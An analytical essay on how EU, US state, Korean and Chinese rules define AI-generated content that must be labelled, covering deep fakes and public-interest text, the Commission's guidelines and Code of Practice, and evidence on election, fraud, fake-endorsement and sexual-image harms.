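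The content must first reproduce enough of its subject's distinctive features to resemble it closely, though it need not be identical. The deployer judges this case by case. A few drawn lines that suggest a politician's hairstyle would probably not be enough, while a video of a man with the politician's face and build would be.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission interprets to include people and things that exist, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. An invented village counts, and so does an AI-generated woman who never lived if she looks like an ordinary human being. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without mechanical aids do not count if they have no potential to mislead.

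A deployer could object that the Commission's broader reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant, and that Parliament and the member states would have left it out if they had meant any realistic scene. The Commission relies on the rule's purpose, which is to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud. An invented eyewitness to an explosion can mislead viewers just as a copy of a real person can. If the court preferred the narrower reading, many synthetic news presenters, customers and crowds would no longer need a label.

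The list of possible subjects excludes very little. "Persons" includes voices and ways of behaving as well as faces, and "objects" range from buildings to consumer goods. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" can be historical scenes or a demonstration of a service. Even a trivial clip, such as a realistic one of a cat opening a fridge, therefore meets the first three conditions.

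Most cases depend on the last condition, that the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, for example if the person in a video really spoke, and truthful if what it shows is correct. Falsely appearing to be either is enough to meet the condition. The message from the synthetic chief executive congratulating employees on accurate results is truthful but inauthentic, so the company must label it.

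Deployers must judge whether content counts as a deep fake by the audience they can reasonably foresee. The AI Act's chatbot rule depends on what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person, but its deep fake test has no such average viewer. A clip can count as a deep fake if children or elderly people are likely to see it and would believe it, even if most other viewers would not. Deployers do not have to plan for every later copy, so a company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter need not assume that the whole internet will see it.

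The EU rule applies regardless of the deployer's intention, so an advertiser cannot avoid it by showing that it never meant to deceive anyone. Arizona's election law, by contrast, covers only fakes made with intent to injure a candidate's reputation, so a campaign can argue that it meant no harm. Ignoring intention makes the EU rule easier to enforce, because a regulator can look at the content, the audience and the setting without having to prove intent.

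Three of the Commission's examples show how the conditions work together. An AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech to an audience is a deep fake, because the scene is plausible and viewers would take it for a recording. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, because it doesn't meet the "existing" condition, although the tower is real. An AI-generated picture on a package is a deep fake if it makes a real product look more appealing or better than it is and could mislead shoppers.

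Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deep fake, but photorealism is not decisive because people's expectations vary by setting. The Commission's other examples include several similar cases that it classifies differently.

| Setting | Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|---|
| Film | a digital replica of a dead actor | real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie |
| Advertising | an AI-generated celebrity promoting something | a real car on an AI-generated background, if the car itself is shown accurately |
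| Voice | clones of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters | an AI voice for an audiobook character, if nobody is misled about the narrator |
| History | realistic Holocaust scenes shared on social media | an AI-generated cartoon of a picture of a historical event |
| Factual television | false depictions of events in a documentary | a presenter in front of an animation of retreating glaciers |

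Small edits, such as removing a passer-by from a wedding picture, correcting colours or reducing noise, usually fall outside the definition of a deep fake because they seldom change what a viewer believes. Similar edits can matter more in journalism. The Commission warns that substantial AI editing of the background of a news photograph may affect whether people see it as authentic. Removing a line of police officers from a picture of a protest may make it a deep fake.

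### How art, satire and news bring back the kind of content

The AI Act has a lighter duty for deep fakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor might show its notice before the first scene instead of across the actor's face. The Commission also applies the lighter duty to AI-generated music in the style of existing artists and to an altered picture that mocks a politician's decisions.

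The word "evidently" limits this lighter treatment considerably. The audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is from its style, where it appears or what people expect there. If this is unclear, the ordinary duty applies. It also applies to content that is recognisably only informative or commercial, such as a video of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product or a teleshopping video with simulated customers.

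When a work is both creative and informative, the Commission says the informative character always prevails, so the deployer must use the standard label. For example, a documentary might use AI to stage a convincing cabinet meeting that no camera recorded. The director may have made many creative choices, but the programme is meant to tell viewers what happened, so it needs the standard label.

A realism test still requires a judgement about the kind of content. If a well-known satirical programme shows an AI-generated video of a finance minister asleep at a summit, a discreet notice may be enough, but a news site that presents the same clip as a report must use a full label. The clip is equally realistic in both cases, so someone has to decide whether the work is mainly meant to inform or to amuse before choosing the label.

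This is a judgement about genre, which is not quite the same as subject. A satire about pensions and a satire about football get the same treatment, whereas a rule limited to politics would treat them differently. Subject can still influence the outcome, because deployers must also consider the content's message when deciding whether it would appear authentic. Another EU rule, on AI-written text, explicitly refers to matters of public interest.

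Genre can be as disputed as subject. In Oregon, Jonathan Lockwood argued in his defence that nobody could mistake the clawed congresswoman in his videos for real footage, and that the videos were satire anyway. Under the EU test, he would need no label if the videos could not mislead anyone, but he would still need a discreet one if they were realistic and evidently satirical.

### Who must label, and since when

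The Commission counts people as professional users, who must label their deep fakes, when they act in the course of business, trade, freelance work or any other activity that regularly brings them an economic benefit. An influencer who earns money from her videos must therefore label deep fakes, but a private person who makes one of his family for a Christmas card does not have to. The company that supplied his software must still make sure that the file carries a mark.

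The exemption leaves a gap on social media, where a private person's fake can reach as many people as an advertisement. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce serious risks from their services, and lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one way to do so. This measure applies to fakes made with any tool, so it could cover a clip altered with ordinary editing software.

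Deep fakes that a deployer generated before the labelling duty began on 2 August 2026 need no label, although the Commission encourages people who hold or share them to add one. For text, the duty depends on the publication date, so an article that an AI system wrote in July but a website published in September is covered. The deep fake rule is hard to enforce because an outsider often can't tell whether a video was generated in July or August.

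Providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to make sure the output carried marks that software could detect. The maximum fine for breaching any of these duties is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

### The voluntary Code of Practice

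The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet these duties. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes its separate commitments for providers and deployers.

Providers who sign the Code commit to making their marks as hard to remove as they can, offering a way to detect them, and testing both before they release a system. The Code also encourages them to include an option for users to add a visible label, which is roughly what California stopped requiring in September. Deployers who sign the Code commit to using an icon or label that people notice under normal conditions. They must generally embed it in the content so that it stays when someone shares the file. A task force is to develop a common EU icon.

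If the Commission finds a code adequate, signing it makes compliance easier to prove. Regulators then focus on whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and may count those commitments in its favour when they set a fine. A company that does not sign has to show in other ways that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information.

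The Code deals mainly with how to mark and label content. A company that signs it still has to decide whether a particular video would fool its audience and whether the video is evidently fiction or partly news.

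## How does the EU decide which AI-written text is of public interest?

The AI Act has a separate rule for written text, based on the text's purpose and subject. Under the second half of Article 50(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Act's deep fake test depends on whether content could pass for authentic, which doesn't help with text because a paragraph about a hospital closure looks the same whether a reporter or a chatbot wrote it.

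Visible labels matter more for text partly because watermarks work less well in text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, as often too short to watermark with even basic reliability. Many news summaries and social media posts are shorter than that.

The Commission's July 2026 guidelines split the rule's wording into three conditions, all of which a text must meet. When it approved the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language, but the duty itself already applies.

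### Published, and meant to inform

A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people could read it, whether all at once or one after another. It can be behind a paywall, and an article on an open website counts even if only a dozen people visit. Private correspondence, messages in a small closed group and texts on a company's internal network don't count. A multinational can therefore send an unlabelled AI-written bulletin on pension reform to 100,000 employees, while a local news site with 2,000 readers may need a label for the same text.

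The text must also be meant to inform the public, which means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Because opinions count, the rule covers editorials as well as news reports. It does not cover short texts that convey nothing of substance.

It is less clear whether the rule covers fiction and humour. In its consultation draft of May, the European Commission (2026) excluded text with an entirely different objective, such as entertainment, and listed novels and poems "in any genre" as outside the rule. The final version drops the entertainment exclusion, and its only literary example is the fantasy novel. A publisher of AI-written satire about a pension reform therefore has less basis for leaving it unlabelled. The guidelines describe the lighter duty for satire and fiction only for deep fakes, so a satirical column that meets the three conditions would apparently need an ordinary label.

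### The list of subjects

The European Commission defines matters of public interest as those that are relevant to society at large and merit public debate or scrutiny. They can be local, national, European or international. It then lists the subjects that qualify:

- politics and democratic processes
- public administration and services
- justice and law enforcement
- fundamental rights
- public security
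- public health
- environmental protection
- consumer safety

The list ends with a catch-all for other political, economic, financial, scientific or cultural developments that may be a "relevant subject of public debate". The draft's catch-all was narrower, covering only developments with "potentially important public implications". Under the final wording, a development doesn't have to be important, as long as people might reasonably debate it. That could include a football club's ticket prices, a museum's decision to return a statue, or a streaming service's decision to cancel a popular series.

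Recipes, horoscopes, crossword clues, hotel descriptions and most match reports are probably not of public interest, but any of them can be, depending on the content. A recipe that recommends raw milk for babies is also about public health, and a match report may become an article about policing if fans riot.

A deployer who wants a narrower reading could rely on the general definition, since many things are open to debate without being relevant to society at large, and the catch-all arguably only illustrates that definition. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, introduces the same list with "such as", which suggests that other subjects could qualify too. Whether a subject is of public interest can also change over time. In 2019, an article comparing the fit of face masks would have interested few people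 outside hospitals, but a few months later it would have been a matter of public interest almost anywhere. Anyone who trains software to recognise such text has to account for these changes.

### The official examples

The Commission gives four examples of text that needs a label unless a human has reviewed it, and four that the rule doesn't cover. It doesn't explain each classification, but the likely reasons are fairly clear.

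| AI-written or AI-altered text | Covered? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision | yes | public administration, even at local level |
| Parts of a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease | yes | public health |
| Report for investors on a listed company's website | yes | financial developments |
| Storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile | yes | public security or public services |
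| Fantasy novel | no | not meant to inform |
| News summary that only the chatbot's user can see | no | not published |
| Consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law | no | not published |
| Advertising copy without claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability | no | subject |

Of the four excluded texts, only the advertising copy seems to be excluded because of its subject. The other three fail one of the earlier conditions. This suggests that the list of subjects limits the duty less than one might expect from its length, at least for text published to inform people.

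The covered examples are also broader than they may seem. The AI summary of the town council article needs its own label, even though a journalist wrote the original. The diet article is covered although AI altered only parts of it. The draft set that example in an academic paper and the final version moved it to a lifestyle website, so a publication doesn't have to be serious or scholarly to be covered. The duty also applies to the storm warning, even though it comes from an expert public body and may be entirely accurate.

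In an advertisement, an AI-written description of a crisp apple drink needs no label, but it may need one if the advertiser adds that the drink lowers cholesterol. Publishing a text can also bring it under the labelling rule, even if the wording stays the same. If a news site copies a chatbot's news summary onto a public page, the site must either label it or have someone review it.

### The exemption for reviewed text

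A deployer can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. The final guidelines, unlike the draft, require at least fact-checking. If the diet article claims that eating less salt relieves symptoms, the reviewer has to check whether that is true, not just whether it sounds plausible. Correcting the grammar, having a written editorial policy or giving quick approval doesn't count as human review. Neither does review by a second AI system, even if a human editor then checks the grammar.

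The alternative is editorial control, where a responsible editor or similar body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including accuracy and the reliability of its sources. This route may suit newspapers better because the Commission requires the editor to have real authority over the text but doesn't mention expertise in its subject.

Neither route requires the reviewer to be independent. The Commission's examples of exempt text include a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report that professionals such as compliance staff have reviewed. The company can therefore publish the report without a label after its own employees check claims it has a commercial interest in making.

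Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission says the public should be able to find the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or function, such as a managing editor. A website can put these in its terms and conditions, and a book can put them in its edition notice, so readers of reviewed text may have to search for them. The Commission is stricter about labels on unreviewed text, which should appear at the start. A deployer can't put them only in the terms of use, because few people read those terms.

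The exemption lasts until AI substantively changes the reviewed text. If an editor approves an AI-written article about a hospital closure and the site's software then rewrites it as bullet points for the mobile app, the app version needs a label unless someone reviews it again. The same applies if an AI tool adds a background paragraph after approval. Fixing a spelling mistake should not end the exemption.

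The rules on translation are less clear. The Commission treats AI translation as standard editing under the provider's duty to mark output, so a translated article needs no watermark. But Article 50's rule on labelling text has no exclusion for standard editing. The Commission's examples of text that qualifies for the review exemption also include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, which would not need the exemption if the labelling duty didn't cover it. A news site that publishes machine translations without checking them may therefore have to label text that the translation company did not have to mark.

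The law also exempts text generated under legal powers to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission gives the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, which can appear on social media without a label or human review if the law authorises it. By contrast, a weather institute would have to label an AI-generated storm warning that no one had reviewed.

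### What established publishers still have to label

Established newspapers already have editors and a company that is legally responsible for what they print, so they can publish an AI-written summary of a council meeting without a label once an editor has approved it. The exemption may therefore leave such publishers with little duty to disclose.

Publishers can now prove review more easily. The first draft of the Code of Practice would have required those relying on the exemption to document their procedures, including the editor-in-chief, the approval date and the final version. The Swedish and Norwegian Unions of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that this would let governments indirectly supervise editorial decisions. They wanted the law to presume that legally responsible media meet the editorial control requirement. The final code doesn't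 go quite that far. All signatories commit to having suitable review policies, but media companies may use their existing procedures and professional standards, as Munch reports. The guidelines also allow this.

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that protects media companies, lets them declare to very large platforms that they exercise editorial control over AI-generated content. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* argues that a company making this declaration is in effect also claiming the AI Act exemption, but that it remains unclear what standard of review is sufficient.

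The duty still matters for publishers that automate on a large scale. If a news site generates 400 summaries a day and an editor needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes more than 33 hours, a full day's work for at least four people. The site can pay for that work, publish fewer summaries or label them. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), another law firm's reading of the draft, calls the exemption narrow because having a human "check" the text is not enough. If authorities enforce it that way, approving hundreds of summaries without reading them closely would not qualify.

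The main argument for the exemption is that the duty targets text nobody takes responsibility for. According to the Code, the risk of deception comes from text published without human review and editorial control. The Commission's examples of text that doesn't qualify for the exemption include a website that posts unreviewed AI articles on EU policy and an unreviewed, self-published book on climate change. A newspaper that makes a false claim about a council member can face a correction request or a lawsuit, and readers can find out whom to complain to. The exemption also gives publishers an extra reason to check facts, because they can then publish the text without a label.

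This defence makes more sense if disclosure is meant to ensure accountability or reduce errors than if it is meant to tell readers whether a machine wrote the text. According to the Code, a label should tell people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make an article more trustworthy, but it doesn't change where the article came from, so the exemption leaves readers without the information the label is supposed to give them.

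The rule also misses some of the unaccountable text it is meant to cover. Under the draft guidelines, people who published text meeting all three conditions could not rely on the AI Act's exclusion for private activity. The final version omits this statement, and its examples of private use include individuals who generate text on various topics in a personal capacity. An unpaid hobbyist who publishes unreviewed AI articles about vaccines on a public blog therefore probably doesn't have to label them, but a local newspaper that publishes such articles without review does.

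The exemption does not cover sound and pictures. If a newspaper's editor reviews an AI-written script about the council and cloned voices of the regular presenters read it on the paper's podcast, the text needs no label but the podcast does. Broadcasters objected to the draft rules on deep fakes partly for this reason. The *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines*, signed by egta, an association of television and radio advertising sellers, and others, argued that media companies already work under human editorial responsibility and that too many labels would make audiences trust them less.

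Anyone who suspects a site of publishing unlabelled AI text can complain to the national authority that enforces the rule. Since reviewed and unreviewed text can look identical, the authority would have to ask the publisher how it reviewed the article.

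## Which harms does each kind of rule catch and miss?

Whether a rule covers the right content depends on where AI-generated content does harm, and the evidence on that is uneven. Researchers and journalists have followed election fakes closely, but fraud and sexual images appear to have hurt far more people.

### Elections

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the state's primary. Up to 20,000 people got the call, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a political consultant hired a New Orleans street magician, who made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls in the United States, fined the consultant $6 million.

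Nobody knows how many people the call kept at home. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that the call could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally. They add that a voice impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, and that rules against such calls had existed for years.

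Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of them they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read to voters, who knew about the arrangement. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 political cases intended to mislead. Making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most in each case.

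Much of the false material in 2024 didn't involve AI. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found that "cheap fakes" made by ordinary means were seven times as common as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the US election. Somebody slowed down a speech by Vice President Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. A disclosure duty limited to AI would cover neither of these, nor the looped clip of President Biden. Vermont's broader definition could cover them, but it would miss a video in which hired actors falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run.

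A worldwide total of 78 seems low, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may be missing many entries. They note, though, that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, has only 133. Databases of notable cases leave out most of the AI-generated election images that ordinary users post. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues, which found that roughly 12% of the images in general users' posts on X about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated.

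Few researchers now argue that AI decided any of the 2024 elections. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, finds no documented case in which a fake video determined a result. The nearest counterexample is a fake audio recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, which circulated in September 2023 during the media silence before a national vote. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, reports that fakes meant to convince people of invented events were less common than researchers had expected, but that people used AI for political purposes in more ways than fact-checkers had foreseen. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* warns that there is too little data to conclude either that AI mattered in 2024 or that it didn't.

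Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026, it had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). More than 70% of the ads had no AI disclosure.

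Those totals need some care, partly because they include harmless uses such as a stock shot of a handshake. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), its staff find ads through news reports, their own viewing and searches for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers favours labelled ads, so the true share without a label may be higher than the project's figure. The $137 million also looks smaller next to total spending. In Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published in May, known AI ads accounted for $19.7 million, roughly 1% of what campaigns for Congress and governor had spent by then.

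Some of the 2026 ads were plainly deceptive in form. In the Texas Senate race, an ad by the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. The Express Tribune reports that the Republican Senate campaign committee instead had an AI version of Talarico read out posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, with "AI-generated" in an easily missed corner of the screen.

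Texas law covered little of this. PolitiFact describes six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico that the group Citizens for Sanity posted almost six months before the election, outside the state's 30-day window. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a bill requiring political ads to disclose AI use passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate.

To see whether state laws change what campaigns do, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025 and ran AI detectors on the text and images. Detectable AI content rose, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with election deepfake laws did not use measurably less of it overall, though they used modestly less in federal races. This is weak evidence against the laws because most of them cover only deceptive fakes, not uses such as having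 a chatbot write a candidate's "About me" page. Detectors also make mistakes, especially with short texts.

Fabricated text rarely appears in counts of election fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. Neither American election laws nor the EU's deep fake rule covers written articles. The EU's text rule applies to whoever uses the AI system, but here the users were undercover operatives who had reason to stay hidden.

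### Invented doctors and other fake experts

South Korean officials linked their planned labelling rules to a surge of fake endorsements. The closest measure of that surge is a count of all illegal online ads for food and pharmaceutical products. Kim reports that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety identified around 59,000 of these ads in 2023, more than 96,700 in 2024 and 68,950 in the first nine months of 2025. Those totals include ads that make a false claim in ordinary writing beside an ordinary photograph.

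The trend is also unclear. Scaled to a full year, the 2025 figure is about 92,000, slightly below 2024, although officials warned in December 2025 that AI was fuelling false ads. Perhaps AI ads were replacing older kinds, or the ministry was finding a smaller share of them. The count depends on how hard the inspectors look and how well they recognise false ads.

In March 2026 the ministry set up a task force on fake expert recommendations and other deceptive food advertising. An international database's record of that event shows how incident counts can depend on the way software classifies news reports. The OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor in which software sorts news reports about AI into actual harm ("incidents"), possible harm ("hazards") and background information. In OECD's *South Korea Launches Task Force to Combat AI-Generated Fake Food Advertising*, the software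 sorted seven reports on the same announcement, putting three under incidents, one under hazards and three under background, and listed the event as a whole as an incident.

The same happened with the government's labelling plan of December 2025. OECD's *South Korea Imposes Labeling Rules on AI-Generated Deceptive Ads* classes two of three reports as incidents and the third as background. A researcher who counted these entries would record two harmful events in Korean advertising, both of them government press announcements, and would not count the thousands of actual ads as separate events.

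These figures don't measure how many people bought something or delayed proper treatment because of a synthetic doctor. They do show that the practice was common enough for a government to change its law, and that it extended beyond medicine. Kim reports that officials saw it spreading to private education, cosmetics and illegal gambling.

### Cloned voices and sexual images

Raza compared the threats researchers study with the harm official bodies record. Of 389 papers on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 71% dealt with video of public figures. One paper dealt with sexual images of private people, which Raza considers the largest category by number of victims.

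The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, recorded 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Raza. In August 2024, fake sexual images of pupils turned up at more than 500 South Korean schools. They circulated mainly in encrypted group chats, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. Raza writes of thousands of victims, but one of the news reports cited for the episode gives an education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers for the year to October. The two figures probably measure different things, and pupils can't report images they don't know exist.

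Fraud with cloned voices or faces is the other large category. In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Most reported cases are smaller and target families, for example with a call in which a "grandchild" needs bail money or a "kidnapped" relative pleads for a ransom. Raza, citing the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses from fraud that uses synthetic media in the billions of dollars. For the comparison with research papers, Raza uses the number of complaints rather than losses, because the FBI counts some voice-clone fraud in its general statistics on business email scams and the dollar amounts are hard to separate.

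Raza is arguing for a change in research priorities, and the comparison mixes units that can't be converted into one another, such as papers, videos and complaints. The data also come mostly from English-speaking countries and Western police forces. Only a very large error would reverse the ranking, though, because the categories with the most victims are also the least reported.

### What incident counts leave out

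A database of AI harms built from news reports will overstate the share that is political. A fake video of a president gets international news coverage, hearings and fact-checks, while a fake nude of a schoolgirl gets none of these and at most adds one to an annual total. Legislators who read the same news may overestimate the political share too.

The incident counts also leave out how much AI-generated content people posted on each subject. Suppose investigators find 500 harmful fakes about health and 500 about travel. If people posted 10,000 AI-generated items about health and a million about travel, then 5% of the health items were harmful but only 0.05% of the travel items. A label required by a health rule would be a hundred times as likely to be on a harmful fake as one required by a travel rule. The argument for basing disclosure duties on subject depends on differences in these rates,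 which almost nobody has measured. The figures for X images and for campaign spending come close, but they cover only how much content was AI-made, not how much of it misled anyone.

A count of incidents gives a television ad seen by millions the same weight as a post seen by 40 people. It also leaves out the most successful fakes, which nobody recognised. In October 2026, 43% of American voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Voters who never found out they had been fooled would have answered no, and some who answered yes may have mistaken a real ad for an AI one.

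Incident counts can therefore show that harm happens in a subject, but a low count can't show that a subject is safe.

### Harms that a label can and cannot reduce

A label can help when the harm comes from a mistaken belief and someone between the maker and the viewer is willing to attach the label. Documented harms vary considerably in how well they meet these two conditions.

Fake sexual images can harm people even when nobody believes they are real. A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if the caption admits that an app made it. A label might spare her the accusation that she posed for it, but the picture would still be there. Kim reports that a Seoul court gave a life sentence to a man whose online blackmail ring exploited or abused more than 200 people, many of them minors whom the ring threatened with manipulated sexual images. A disclosure duty does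 little about these harms, however it defines the content it covers. Criminal law, fast removal and services such as StopNCII.org, which helps platforms recognise and block intimate images that victims have reported, deal with them directly.

A scam caller won't disclose that a voice is AI-generated, because the victim pays only while believing it's real. A machine-readable mark doesn't help much either. Raza points out that a live call has no signature for the phone to verify, and that messaging services often damage or destroy watermarks when they re-encode a file. Real-time detection on the phone or network would help more, but researchers have barely worked on it.

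Labelling rules are partly effective against synthetic doctors who sell supplements. An established company with a trademark and a tax number has more reason to obey such a rule than a seller who changes websites every month. But the rule can still be useful against the second seller, because showing that the doctor is artificial and the label is missing takes a regulator or platform less time than proving that the pills don't work.

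Campaign ads are the best case for labels because the sponsor is usually known, wants to stay in public life and already has to state who paid for the ad. But a label may not undo the damage. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that ads can influence even voters who recognise them as AI. Ridout also worries about people who respond to fakes by believing nothing. A politician can exploit that attitude by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend. Labelling fake content doesn't prevent this, because the recording is real.

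### Six items under five rules

The five rules below all require visible labels, and they differ sharply in what they cover. To compare them, suppose that each of six items appears where the rule in question applies:

- In the week before a vote, a political consultant sends out a recorded call in which a cloned candidate tells supporters to stay home because officials have postponed the election.
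- A supplement company posts a realistic video of a doctor who doesn't exist.
- A travel company illustrates its packing tips with a photorealistic picture of an invented bay.
- A health website publishes an AI-written article on diets for a disease, with a dangerous mistake that nobody checked for.
- A campaign posts an AI-generated cartoon that attacks a senator and is obviously a drawing.
- A professional fraudster phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice.

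Four of the items can do serious harm by deceiving people, but the travel picture and the cartoon pose no such risk, or no more than any other stock photo or cartoon.

| Item | Harmful? | Vermont election law | Korean rule on endorsers | EU deep fake rule | EU text rule | China's general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned candidate says stay home | yes | covered | not covered | covered | not covered | covered |
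| Synthetic doctor sells supplements | yes | not covered | covered | covered | not covered | covered |
| Photorealistic travel picture | no | not covered | not covered | covered | not covered | covered |
| Unreviewed AI article on diets | yes | not covered | not covered | not covered | covered | covered |
| Cartoon attacks a senator | no | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | covered |
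| Cloned relative in a scam call | yes | not covered | not covered | covered | not covered | covered |
| **Harmful items missed (of 4)** | | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Harmless items covered (of 2)** | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A few cells are open to argument. The EU test depends only on whether the picture would falsely appear authentic, though the travel company might object that no reader of packing tips cares whether the bay is real. The fraudster counts as a professional deployer because the scam is a regular source of income, but only on a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines. In China, the service that generated the cartoon does not have to label it, but a platform that finds the metadata does.

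The three narrow rules require no unnecessary disclosures but miss three-quarters of the harm. China's rule catches all of the harm but requires labels on everything. The EU deep fake rule falls between them, with one missed harm and one unnecessary disclosure.

The broad rules would do worse in practice than the table suggests, because coverage doesn't guarantee a label. The consultant and the fraudster depend on deception and would ignore the duty. That leaves the EU deep fake rule with at most two labels, one on the synthetic doctor and one on the harmless bay, and the travel company is the more likely of the two to comply. China's rules do better here because generator services must add labels themselves, which catches careless fakers, though a determined one can use a different tool or remove the label.

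Harmless items make up a third of the table but nearly all of what people generate, so each "covered" in the travel row represents an enormous number of holiday pictures, product shots and office scenes. The harm from over-inclusion depends on whether viewers learn to ignore labels that appear on all of them.

Small changes can determine whether a rule covers an item. For example, the EU text rule no longer covers the diet article once an editor has checked it, even if the editor misses the mistake.

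Two older fakes show how much these details matter. Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI?* describes how Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated images in 2023 of Donald Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republican voters disliked. The campaign mixed them with real photographs and added no disclaimer. The images were realistic and damaged a candidate, so they fit Vermont's definition well, but they appeared in June, long before the pre-election period that Vermont's rule covers. The radio host Mark Kaye made an image of Trump smiling with his arms around a group of Black women and shared it with more than a million Facebook followers. It flattered Trump, so it would probably need no notice in Vermont even on the eve of an election. The EU rule would require both the campaign and Kaye to label their images at any time of year.

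### Does deception stay within a few subjects?

The case for topic-based rules is that people who use AI to deceive others usually want something they can get only through certain subjects. Deception about elections, money and health accounts for nearly all the documented harm that a label could reduce. The table partly supports this case. Together, the Vermont, Korean and EU text rules cover every harmful item except the scam call, which no label would stop, and they cover neither harmless item. No single broad rule in the table does as well.

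Even in elections, where a fake has an obvious use, half of the cases that Kapoor and Narayanan examined involved no deception. Deception is probably much rarer in birthday cards and recipe pictures. On this view, a universal duty would add a vast number of labels but catch only a few more deceptions, and a legislature that discovers a new problem area can add it to the list of subjects that require disclosure.

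The argument against subject-based rules is that any list of subjects shows deceivers which subjects are not covered. The table favors narrow rules because it includes exactly one item from each rule's own subject. If the diet article were replaced with a fake video of a bank's chief executive announcing a freeze on withdrawals, all three narrow rules would miss it, while the EU deep fake rule and China's rule would both cover it. Legislatures also add subjects slowly. Korean officials were already describing fake experts in cosmetics ads in December 2025, almost a year before the cosmetics ban was due to take effect. The broader rule on endorsers closed part of that gap in June.

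Korea's experience doesn't quite prove that a rule covering one subject displaces fakes into others, though people who predict displacement often have it in mind. The fake experts spread into education, cosmetics and gambling before the country had any AI labelling rule for endorsements, so the sellers were seeking profit rather than escaping a rule. Proving displacement would require counts of fakes by subject before and after a rule took effect in one of them. Gueorguieva and colleagues come closest, but they compare states rather than subjects.

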